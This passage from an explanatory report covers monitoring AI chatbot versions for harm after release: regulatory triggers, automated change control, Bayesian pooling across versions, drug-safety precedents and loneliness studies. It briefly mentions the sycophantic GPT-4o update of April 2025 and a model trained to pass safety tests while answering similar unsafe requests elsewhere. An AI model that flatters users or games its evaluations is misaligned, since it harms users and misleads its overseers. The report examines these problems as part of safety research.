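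This law defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that made psychosis slightly more likely in thousands of separate users would not meet that definition, however many people it harmed in total.

### Changes that the rules leave out

The rules depend on different features of a change, so one update can trigger a duty under one rule and none under another.

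| Rule | What triggers a duty | Changes it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Any change to a chatbot that is not a medical device |
| EU high-risk rules | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Any change to a system outside the high-risk categories |
| EU compute test | Another company's use of more than a third of the original training compute | System prompts, classifiers, routers and small fine-tunes |
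| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Changes that affect only harms outside the systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | A new system prompt or router around an unchanged model |

The small company whose app gave advice about cleaning products could put someone in hospital by deleting a warning about toxic fumes from its system prompt. This change would probably trigger none of the five duties, because it would use no training compute and would not modify the frontier model, and the app is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system.

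A router can change the risk just as easily. A provider might start sending conversations about suicide to a smaller model. Both models may have published safety results, but neither set of results covers the router's choice between them. If the product is a medical device, the FDA's rules could require new evidence because they apply to the whole product, but the provider of an ordinary chatbot might not have to produce any.

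### Triggers based on behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger. One is a capability trigger, which would require the provider to repeat its full evaluation if an update moved benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly changed how often the model refused a fixed set of unsafe requests, or added a dangerous capability.

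Under a drift trigger, a provider would have to update its documentation if replies to a large, fixed set of prompts changed by more than a set amount under the same model name. Under a component trigger, the provider would have to publicly log any change in the system prompt, classifiers, router, tools, search sources or computing budget within a fixed period.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how the choice of tests can determine whether a changed model gets a full evaluation. The update added no obvious dangerous capability and did well on OpenAI's standard tests, so the capability trigger might not have applied. The drift trigger might have applied, but it would have required only new documentation. A full evaluation would have been guaranteed only if the refusal tests or benchmarks had covered sycophancy.

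Component triggers would cover the deleted warning and the new router, but only if the small company running the app also had to report. Abraham and Bucknall designed their proposal mainly for providers that host models. They leave open-weight models for future work.

Any fixed test gives providers a reason to optimise for it. A provider could train its model to refuse every request in the safety tests while the model became more willing to answer similar requests elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection. They suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but admit that this would only reduce the problem. Component triggers are less exposed to it because they don't depend on a score, but they rely on the provider's honesty, since outsiders can't see most system prompts or routers.

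Six of the nine model providers in the study also contractually restrict benchmarking by outside testers, either directly or through broad bans on using the service to compete. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. They expect providers to resist the triggers, which would add costs and make audits more likely. They leave regulators to negotiate the thresholds. A low threshold might require a provider to repeat a full evaluation every few weeks, while a high one would exempt many of the changes that now go unreported.

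### Turning a plan into automatic decisions

AEGIS is software that applies a change control plan's criteria each time a manufacturer retrains a medical model. It approves the new model, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm warns that the model already in use may be unsafe. The alarm matters because a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event in the FDA's device database.

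Afdideh and colleagues first tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They ran 11 assessments using past records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from the public PhysioNet dataset. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved all six models. The researchers designed the other five to produce particular decisions, for example by corrupting the data, so those results show that the rules work as written but don't show whether they would catch an unexpected fault.

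These rules can conflict. The seventh retrained model found 70.2% of sepsis cases, down from 72.3% for the original, and AEGIS sent it for clinical review. The eighth found 69.7%, but AEGIS approved it and raised an alarm about the model already in use. Without the alarm component, the same rules would have sent the eighth model for review too. A manufacturer that adopted this design would need to decide whether an alarm about the old model justifies a lower standard for its replacement.

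A more realistic test checked whether AEGIS could detect when patients came from a different hospital. With batches of 100 patients, its drift score was higher for every batch from the new hospital than for any from the original one, but no batch reached the threshold for action. With 200 patients per batch, 11% of the new hospital's batches reached it, and with 500, all did. A hospital with 20 such patients a week would need about six months to collect 500. None of the 100 batches of each size from the original hospital caused a false alarm, so by the rule of three the false-alarm rate could still be up to 3% per batch.

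The second trial tested a model that outlines tumours on brain scans, using scans of 2,601 people from the BraTS dataset. The model's score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely its outlines match an expert's. AEGIS approved five of 12 updates. The eighth update scored 0.723, well above the safety minimum of 0.676, but AEGIS rejected it because the last approved version had scored 0.742. Comparing each update with the last approved version prevents small losses from accumulating. But AEGIS compared only the average scores, and scores varied so much between patients that the difference of 0.019 may have been due to chance.

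Both trials were simulations on past data, with conventional models and thresholds chosen for illustration. AEGIS detects changes in the patients' data but does not directly detect changes in how those data relate to disease. Afdideh and colleagues did not measure the staff time or computing AEGIS would need, or test a language model. A chatbot's manufacturer would need reliable scores for the chatbot's replies before using rules like these.

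## Combining evidence from several versions

Suppose a chatbot's new version has met every legal requirement, and in its first weeks the safety team confirms six cases of a particular harm among its users. The team would have expected three at the background rate. The earlier versions together had 100 cases, the same number as expected.

The team could analyse the new version alone, which gives a rate ratio of 2. It could combine all the versions, which gives 106 cases against an expected 103, or a ratio of 1.03. Or it could use partial pooling, which gives an estimate between the two.

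The ratio of 2 is very uncertain, because a harmless version would have six or more cases by chance about 8% of the time. The ratio of 1.03 is based on the assumption that the new version carries exactly the same risk as the old ones, so it would hide most harms that the update introduced. With partial pooling, the estimate stays close to the earlier versions' average if the new version has few cases or the earlier versions had risks similar to one another. It moves towards the new version's own ratio as cases accumulate.

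### The hierarchical model

Statisticians usually do partial pooling with a hierarchical model. One level describes the number of cases in each version, and the other describes how much the versions' risks differ:

Y_v ~ Poisson(E_v × e^(θ_v))

θ_v ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | One version |
| Y_v | Number of cases observed in that version |
| E_v | Number of cases expected at the background rate, given how much people used the version |
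| θ_v | Natural logarithm of the version's true rate ratio (0 means no excess, 0.69 means a doubled rate) |
| μ | Average of θ across versions |
| τ | Standard deviation of θ across versions, or how much their true risks differ |

If τ is 0.2, about 95% of versions have a rate ratio within a factor of 1.5 of the typical ratio. If τ is 0.8, the factor is 4.8.

The sampling variance of the logarithm of an observed rate ratio is roughly 1/Y_v. When μ and τ are known, the estimate for a version is therefore approximately:

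B × ln(Y_v/E_v) + (1 − B) × μ, where B = τ² / (τ² + 1/Y_v)

In the example, the earlier versions show no excess on average, so μ is 0. The logarithm of the new version's ratio is 0.693 and 1/Y_v is 0.167. With τ = 0.2, B is 0.19, the estimate is 0.134, and the rate ratio is e^0.134, or 1.14. With τ = 0.8, B is 0.79 and the rate ratio is 1.73. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the average.

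If the team investigates every version with an estimated ratio above 1.5, the same six cases lead to an investigation when τ is 0.8 but not when it is 0.2. A numerical calculation without the approximation gives slightly lower ratios, 1.11 when τ is 0.2 and 1.66 when it is 0.8. In that calculation, the probability that the new version raises the rate at all is 71% for the smaller τ and 89% for the larger.

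Shrinkage can also make a version look worse than it does on its own data. If earlier versions typically raised the rate by half and τ is 0.2, a new version with three cases where three were expected would have an estimated ratio of 1.44 rather than 1.

### Estimating how much versions differ

To estimate τ, the team compares the spread among earlier versions with the spread that chance alone would produce. Suppose five versions each had 10 expected cases, and the actual numbers were 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15. The variance of their log rate ratios is 0.083, which is less than the variance of about 0.10 that chance alone would produce, so the usual estimate of τ is zero.

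That does not prove the versions were equally safe. With only five versions, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to about 0.8, so it includes both values in the example. Twenty versions with the same spread would lower the upper limit to about 0.3, but releasing that many would take more than three years at one every 60 days.

The average μ is uncertain for the same reason. However many people use each version, the variance of the estimate of μ can't fall below τ² divided by the number of versions. With five versions and a τ of 0.8, the 95% interval for the typical rate ratio would run from half the estimate to double it, even with millions of cases.

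A Bayesian analysis handles this by giving τ a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data come in. When there are few versions, the prior largely determines the result. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) advise analysts to pay most attention to the prior's scale, because it largely controls how much information the analysis borrows across versions. They add that analysts can specify the whole prior before seeing the new data, which is useful when submitting evidence to a regulator.

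For AI models, the team should fix the prior before release and report results for several values of τ. A provider that chose τ after seeing the six cases could pick 0.2 and avoid an investigation. The choice of τ should also depend on the harm. If an update has passed a non-inferiority test on self-harm prompts, the team has some reason to use a small τ for self-harm, but not for harmful purchases.

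### Borrowing less when the data conflict

A single value of τ applies the same assumption to every new version, including one that is clearly different. A robust mixture prior allows for this by combining two possibilities. In one, the new version resembles the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier versions say almost nothing about its risk. The analyst gives the first possibility a starting weight w and then updates it:

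new weight = w × L₁ / [w × L₁ + (1 − w) × L₂]

L₁ is how probable the new data are if the new version resembles the earlier ones, and L₂ is how probable they are if it doesn't. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) explains that the analysis then borrows most from the old data when the old and new data agree, and least when they conflict.

The table uses a starting weight of 80%, a τ of 0.2 for a version that resembles the earlier ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for one that doesn't. It uses the same approximation as before.

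| New version's cases | Raw ratio | Estimate with τ = 0.2 alone | Weight left on the earlier versions | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, with 3 expected | 2 | 1.14 | 79% | 1.26 |
| 60, with 30 expected | 2 | 1.63 | 24% | 1.89 |
| 12, with 3 expected | 4 | 1.57 | 1% | 3.56 |

The mixture works well when the conflict is obvious, as in the last row. In the first row it barely changes the weight, because six cases are too few to show whether the new version differs. In the first weeks after a release, the team would still need to rely on its own judgement of how similar the versions are.

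A commensurate prior centres the new version's θ on the value for the earlier versions and estimates how far θ may differ from that value. In Chen and colleagues' default settings, the standard deviation of this difference is either about 0.07, which forces the versions to have nearly identical values of θ, or roughly 0.6 and above, which lets the new version's θ differ almost freely. They warn that these settings need checking for each problem.

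The power prior is simpler because it counts each earlier case as a fraction of a case. Suppose earlier versions had 40 cases against an expected 40, and the new version has 20 against an expected 10. With a weight of one quarter, the earlier record counts as 10 cases against an expected 10. The combined total is then 30 against 20, a ratio of 1.5. If the earlier cases had full weight, the ratio would be 1.2. In the normalised form of this prior, the analyst also estimates the weight from the data.

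These papers define their symbols differently, so it helps to check the definitions before copying settings. In Chen and colleagues' commensurate prior, τ is a precision, so a large τ means more borrowing, while here it means less. In *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), w is the weight on the possibility that the earlier data are irrelevant. A team that copied a w of 0.8 from one paper into software that follows the other would borrow far more or far less than it intended.

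### Borrowing with real drug reports

Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, tried a mixture prior on reports to the FDA about 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. When they analysed one side effect of a drug, they borrowed from reports of medically similar side effects of the same drug, not from other versions of the product. The more similar the closest of these side effects was, the more weight they gave the borrowed evidence.

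Haguinet and colleagues tested the method by checking whether it gave a signal for side effects before manufacturers added them to US labels between 2016 and 2019. It found 57.0% of them, compared with 50.1% for a standard analysis without borrowing, and on average it found them more than five months earlier. It also gave more false alarms, with 14.5% of its signals correct, compared with 16.1% for the standard analysis. With a stricter threshold, which they tried after seeing the main results, borrowing was slightly better on both measures, finding 51.4% of the side effects with 16.4% of its signals correct.

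Borrowing helped most where there were few reports. Among pairs of a drug and a side effect with three reports or fewer, it found 26.0% of the later label changes with no loss of precision, compared with 10.9% for the standard analysis. A recently released model version also has few reports. Most of the researchers work for the drug company GSK. Nobody can yet score a method for chatbots in this way, because there is no official record of confirmed chatbot harms.

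### The trade-off in power

Full pooling is the most powerful option when all versions cause the same harm, but it can dilute a harm that only one version causes. Partial pooling has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* notes that a lone signal in a group "loses strength" when analysts share information across related events.

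The loss depends on how large the harm is. The table gives exact Poisson results for the earlier example, in which five versions each have 5.8 expected background cases. A single test of all the data signals once there are 39 cases in total, while a separate test of each version signals once that version has 13.

| | All five versions raise the rate by half | Only one raises it by half | Only one triples it |
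|---|---|---|---|
| One test of all the data | 77% | 12% | 62% |
| Separate tests | 42% that at least one signals | 10% for the harmful version | 88% for the harmful version |

If only one version raises the rate by half, the pooled test has a 12% chance of detecting the increase and that version's own test has a 10% chance. The normal approximation gives 15% and 18%, which would favour testing separately. The exact figure for the separate test is lower partly because a threshold of 13 cases gives each separate test a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, stricter than the 1% allowed.

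Neither testing each version separately nor pooling their data is likely to detect a 50% increase in one short-lived version. If one version triples the rate, testing it separately is clearly better, and also identifies the version responsible. With a signal from the pooled data, the team would still have to work out which version caused it.

The team can run both kinds of test and keep the total false-alarm rate below 5% if it raises the thresholds to 41 cases for the pooled data and 14 for each version. It would then have at least a 67% chance of detecting a 50% increase shared by all five versions, and at least an 82% chance of detecting a tripled rate in one of them.

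### Antidepressants and a warning for a whole class

Drug regulators pool evidence from different products when they suspect a whole class of drugs causes harm. In 2004, the FDA combined 24 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and adolescents. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, about 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

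No single trial could have established this. The average trial had about 180 patients, so with equal groups it would have had roughly four cases on the drug and two on placebo. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that such trials also usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal.

*Suicide in pediatrics* reports that the FDA ordered a boxed warning on all antidepressants on 15 October 2004. The trials had mostly tested two newer types of antidepressant, so the warning also covered drugs with little or no direct evidence from young patients.

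Analyses of individual drugs had been less conclusive. According to an FDA (2006) briefing, Eli Lilly's pooled trials of Prozac, presented in 1991, showed no increase in suicidal behaviour, and most of an FDA committee saw no clear evidence of a risk in adults. The label stayed the same. *Suicide attempts in clinical trials with paroxetine randomised against placebo* (Aursnes, Tvete and colleagues, 2005) found seven suicide attempts on paroxetine and one on placebo across 16 trials. With so few events, the estimated probability that the drug raised the rate still depended on the choice of prior. It was 90% with a pessimistic prior and somewhat lower with two more neutral ones.

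The FDA later examined adults too, pooling 372 trials with 99,231 participants (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009, *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*). The drugs increased the risk of suicidal behaviour in people under 25 but not in older adults. A risk limited to young people would be hard to see in trials of adults of all ages, so the Prozac result is weak evidence for or against class-level analysis. A team that pooled data on chatbot users of all ages could miss a harm limited to teenagers in the same way, however many versions it included.

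Researchers have disputed both the size of the effect and the decision to warn about the whole class. *The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)* describes two later reviews of trials in young people. One found suicidal behaviour in 3% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other found a significant increase, from 25 to 40 per 1,000. Medical News Today's coverage of the adult analysis includes the judgement that the risk "varies greatly between individual drugs", which a single warning cannot convey.

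*Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* claims that the warning led to fewer prescriptions and more deaths by suicide, and notes that the committee that recommended it was not unanimous. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reviewed the research behind such claims and concluded that the trial evidence justified the warning. They rejected a study that had seemed to clear fluoxetine (the drug in Prozac), because its measure of suicidality was probably invalid. The claim about deaths is based on trends in prescriptions and suicides, which other changes could also explain. The evidence that the drugs increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour comes from randomised trials, though those trials cannot show whether the warning saved lives.

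A class warning can also turn out to be wrong. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning that semaglutide and two related weight-loss drugs had carried since their approval. The FDA says it based the warning on reports from people taking various older weight-loss medicines. Drugs of the same type as semaglutide carried no such warning when sold for diabetes. The FDA had grouped the drugs by use, and the later trials found no increased risk.

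### What counts as a class of AI models

A safety team that pools evidence from several AI models has to decide which of them belong together. It could group them by base weights, developer, training method or use.

Shared base weights are the most plausible reason to expect similar risks across versions, because versions fine-tuned from the same base model keep much of what it learned. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gao and colleagues' test had trouble distinguishing some closely related Llama models, but it compared how they continued Wikipedia passages, and models that do this similarly may still answer suicidal users differently. Further training can also quickly change how a model treats people, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

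Grouping by developer is easier, since every report that identifies the model also identifies its developer. However, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found no sign that answers differed by developer when models from two developers did one narrow task, supplying prior estimates for statistical analyses. Answers from the two developers' models had correlations of 0.985 and 0.991 in two tests, almost the same as those for repeated answers from one model (0.983 and 0.992). If harms followed this pattern, a developer's models would have no more in common with each other than with a competitor's. The task had nothing to do with harm, so the result is only a reason to check whether harms do follow it.

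Models trained by the same method could also share a fault. If the reward based on users' ratings did contribute to GPT-4o's sycophancy, other models trained on such ratings might have the same problem. This hypothesis is based on one incident, and outsiders could test it only if developers disclosed which models they had trained this way.

Models with the same use, such as companion chatbots, have similar users and therefore similar background rates. But the weight-loss drugs show that a shared use does not imply a shared harm, and differences in use can also create false signals. *Comparative Safety Profiles of Oncology Biosimilars vs. Originators in Europe* (Nikitina, Santi Laurini and colleagues, 2023) compared pooled reports on the biosimilars of three cancer drugs with reports on the originals. The rituximab biosimilars had signals for rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and a type of lymphoma.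 The lupus and lymphoma signals came from one brand, Truxima, and the arthritis signal came from Truxima and one other brand.

In almost all of these reports, the supposed side effect was the disease the patient was taking the drug to treat. Nikitina and colleagues think the reporters probably meant that the treatment had failed. Similarly, a chatbot popular with depressed people could attract many reports of depression without causing depression. Nikitina and colleagues could trace the signals only because the reports named the brand, so a team that pools reports from several AI versions should keep a record of which version each report is about.

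A hierarchical model can include several of these groupings as separate levels, each with its own τ. With five or six versions, though, the team could not distinguish differences between developers from differences between base models. It is more realistic to start by pooling versions that share a base model, one harm at a time, and to treat any wider grouping as a hypothesis to test.

### Hierarchical models in AI research

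AI researchers already use partial pooling, mainly for test results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK's AI Security Institute for analysing evaluations, even those with 20 or fewer results each. The software can share information between related tests, and its developers suggest model families as another possible level of grouping. They assume that models with similar parameters will perform similarly, but do not present this as a finding.

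Other researchers have applied the method to different groupings. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses HiBayES to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions. *DEPART* (2026) separates the effect of a language on test scores from the effects of particular models and benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pools results from five laboratory tasks in a trial of whether AI helps beginners. The researchers compared how well pooled and unpooled models predicted results left out of the fitting, and chose a pooled one. A team with a long enough series of versions could choose between pooled and unpooled models in the same way.

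None of these studies uses reports of harm. The closest is *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). Like people who report harms, people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not typical users. Morandi and Viswanathan took a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, simulated users who were more likely to rate some answers than others, and tried to estimate the true share of good answers. They pooled data by topic, not by model version.

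A simple average of the simulated ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Hierarchical models with weak priors were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points only when the researchers also supplied rough information on how often users gave a thumbs-up and how much more often they gave a thumbs-down.

The result comes from simulated feedback, but harm reports have the same weakness because partial pooling cannot correct for unknown differences in how often people report. Suppose the expected count of three in the opening example came from reports on earlier versions, and the new version's more visible report button doubled the share of cases people reported. The expected count would then be six even if the risk were unchanged, whatever value of τ the team chose.

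## Studying harms that take years to appear

Pooling reports from several versions still counts each case against the version the person was using at the time. This makes more sense for an injury that follows a single reply than for emotional dependence on a chatbot, which can grow over hundreds of conversations with a series of models. A doctor's loss of skill, a change in someone's beliefs and withdrawal from friends can also develop over a long history of use. If such a harm takes three years to appear, a provider that releases a model every 60 days will have released about 18 more by then.

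### Diethylstilbestrol: a harm that appeared in the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. According to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, an estimated 2 to 4 million pregnant women took it or a similar drug. In the 1960s, doctors identified a cluster of women aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Vaginal cancer is rare, usually of another type, and mostly affects women over 50, so the cluster stood out. Investigators found a strong link between these cancers and DES taken by the patients' mothers during pregnancy.

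*Cancer of the vagina* dates the first description of the link between diethylstilbestrol (DES) and this cancer to 1971, 33 years after doctors began prescribing the drug. The daughters who developed it had been exposed during the first 16 weeks of their mothers' pregnancies, and most were diagnosed between the ages of 14 and 22. About 1 in 750 exposed daughters developed the cancer. A study that followed the mothers for only a few years would have missed it, however many took part.

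Researchers are still measuring the cancer risk from prenatal exposure to DES. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) uses cancer registries to compare women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier. Year of birth is a crude measure of exposure because many women born from 1947 to 1971 had mothers who never took DES.

The drug stayed the same throughout, whereas a chatbot user may be exposed to a dozen models. Loneliness and dependence are also much more common than this cancer.

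### Following people across versions

A cohort study follows the same people over time and repeatedly measures their exposure and health. For a chatbot, researchers would record which version each person used, on which dates, for how long and for what purpose. Purpose matters because an hour of programming is unlikely to have the same effect as an hour of emotional conversation. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, distinguished between such uses.

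The team should treat exposure as time-varying, updating each person's total use as it grows. Comparing people who had used a chatbot for two years with everyone else, counting from each person's first day of use, would make long use look safer than it is. Anyone who quit in the first year because of a harm could not be in the two-year group. Epidemiologists call a related error immortal time bias.

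Loneliness is another difficulty because it can be both a cause and a result of heavy use. A team that ignores users' earlier loneliness may blame the chatbot for a problem that already existed, but holding loneliness constant throughout the study may remove part of the chatbot's effect. *Comparison of Different Modeling Approaches for Prescription Opioid Use* handles the same kind of problem with a marginal structural model, which gives more weight to people whose exposure was unusual for someone with their history. If 80% of lonely people became heavy users, each lonely heavy user would count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each lonely light user as 1/0.2 = 5. After weighting, heavy and light use would be equally common among lonely people. The weighting corrects only for differences the team has measured.

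### Weighted cumulative exposure

A total number of hours treats last week's use and use from two years ago as equally important. Weighted cumulative exposure (WCE) gives each period its own weight:

WCE(u) = Σ w(u − t) × X(t)

Here u is the date on which the team measures the harm, X(t) is the amount of use in an earlier period t, and w(u − t) is the weight given to use that long before u. The sum covers every period in a chosen time window. Analysts estimate the weights from the data by fitting a flexible curve, so they need not decide in advance which period matters most (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023, *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology*).

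The table applies the formula to an invented user over two years. Each of eight models is the default for one quarter (three months), and the formula gives the most weight to use about nine months ago. The last column shows which models scored high on a test of flattery.

| Default model | Hours per week | Quarters ago | Weight | Weighted hours | Flattering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
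| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.50 | No |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.60 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |

The user's weighted exposure is 5.55 hours per week. If each weighted hour raised the logarithm of the harm's rate by 0.1, the user's rate would be e^0.555, or 1.74, times that of a non-user. If the user had never used model 8, the rate would still be 1.72 times that of a non-user. Anyone who named only model 8 in a report of the harm would therefore be blaming a model that contributed almost nothing to it.

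Weighted exposure also depends on when the hours were spent. This user spent 468 hours with the chatbot in total. Someone who spread the same number of hours evenly over the last two quarters would have a weighted exposure of only 2.7.

The right time window for measuring exposure depends on the harm. *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival* reanalysed a trial of a cancer drug and found that a window of 120 days fitted the data better than one or two years, and that only doses from the last two or three weeks made much difference. *Predicted 25-hydroxyvitamin D over the adult lifetime* studied ovarian cancer using vitamin D levels from age 20 onwards, but left out the last two years. Nobody knows which window suits dependence on chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so in October 2026 nobody had used it for four full years.

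### Three ways to define exposure

A team could define exposure as the current version, as total use, or as use of versions that share a trait.

| Exposure | Value for this user | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | Model 8, 3 hours per week | Does the harm appear soon after people start using this version? | Delayed effects of earlier versions |
| Total use | 468 hours, or 5.55 weighted hours per week | Do people who use the chatbot more suffer more harm? | Differences between versions |
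| Use of versions with a shared trait | 234 hours, or 3.20 weighted hours per week | Do people suffer more harm after using flattering models? | Effects of traits that nobody measured |

To use the third definition, the team must score every version on the same test, using saved replies for versions the provider has retired.

Different traits can also occur in the same models. If the three flattering models in the example were also the only ones with a long memory of past conversations, even data from a hundred million users would not show which trait caused the harm.

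### When everyone changes version on the same day

Suppose a provider moves all its users to a new default on 1 December, and their average loneliness score then rises from 2.00 to 2.20. The new model may have made people lonelier, but so may winter. A simple model of the scores shows why more data would not settle the question:

score of person i on day t = a(i) + b(v) + c(t)

Here a(i) is the person's usual score, b(v) is the effect of the version in use, and c(t) is the effect of the date. If everyone uses the same version on any given day, the team could add 0.1 to the new version's effect, subtract 0.1 from the effect of every day it was in use, and get the same predicted scores. Statisticians say the two effects are not identified.

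Switching all users to a new default model at the same time makes it easier to reconstruct which default model people were exposed to. If the provider publishes the date of each switch, people who remember when they used the app can work out which one it was, even if they didn't know its name at the time. But to measure that model's effect, the team needs people who were using different versions on the same day.

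The provider can measure an update's effect by withholding it from a randomly chosen group. If that group's loneliness score rises from 2.00 to 2.15 over a winter while everyone else's rises by 0.20, the new model accounts for only 0.05 of the larger increase. The other 0.15 would have happened anyway.

A staggered rollout, in which random groups receive the update on different dates, also works, but only until the last group gets it. If the groups are eight weeks apart and people use the chatbot for five hours a week, the groups differ by only 40 hours of exposure to the new version. That may be enough to detect an early effect on mood, but probably not an effect that takes a year to appear. To detect the slower effect, the provider would have to withhold the update for longer, which raises practical and ethical problems.

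Outsiders can sometimes use differences in access that the provider creates for other reasons. For example, business customers kept GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for 49 days after other ChatGPT users lost access to it. A team could compare how the two groups changed over those weeks, but it would have to assume that they would otherwise have followed similar trends. People who use ChatGPT at work may differ too much from those who use it at home for that assumption to hold.

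Developers who pin their software to a fixed model snapshot offer another comparison, with a similar weakness. The bias is worse when users choose the version themselves. Suppose 5% of all users are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and dependent users are ten times as likely as others to keep an old model. About 34% of the old model's users would then be dependent, even if the model had no effect on dependence. Measuring how each person changes over time removes the effect of stable differences between people, but not the bias that arises when someone chooses the old model because they have started to feel worse.

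Losing a familiar model may itself cause distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of such disruptions may vary with the kind of change and how the provider designs it. If a trial withholds an update from some users, a difference between the groups could therefore come from the new model or from the switch itself. To separate these effects, the provider could also randomly assign new users to the old or new model, since they have no earlier model to lose.

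### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

The best-known experiment on chatbots and well-being is a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports results for the 981 of 2,539 recruits who completed it. They used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

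*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds data from ordinary ChatGPT users. At the end of the trial, participants were less lonely on average but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

People who used ChatGPT for longer tended to socialise less by the end of the study (correlation −0.217). Length of use accounted for about 5% of the variation in how socialising changed. The researchers had not randomly assigned how long people used it, and those who socialised less at the start also used it slightly more.

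Phang and colleagues reported better results for voice than for text when they held usage time constant. But the assigned mode can change how long people use ChatGPT, so holding that time constant can bias a randomised comparison. A revised account, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effects of the assigned modes or conversation types.

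Phang and colleagues list the trial's length and its reliance on self-reports among its limitations, but not a possible model update. An update that reached all the groups equally would not bias comparisons between them, but it could affect changes from the start of the trial to the end.

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months from late 2024. Most showed little change in how emotional their conversations were, but in a small group emotional language became more frequent. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused this. OpenAI has a GPT-4o snapshot dated 20 November 2024, so the model behind the voice mode may also have changed during those months. The researchers did not analyze the periods before and after any update separately.

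Two other short experiments had different results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. A trial with 183 people split into two equal groups, and no adjustment for starting scores, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which linked chatbot conversations to greater loneliness. An experiment of that size can detect much smaller effects, but only those that appear within four weeks.

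Two studies published in 2026 lasted about 12 months. In one, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four countries up to four times. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People whose social use of chatbots increased felt more emotionally isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Isolation also predicted greater use. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

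Folk and Dunn measured people's natural social use of chatbots in general, not their use of any particular version. Participants probably used many models over the year, and the results can't show whether some did more harm than others.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional or custom characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 362.5 days. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

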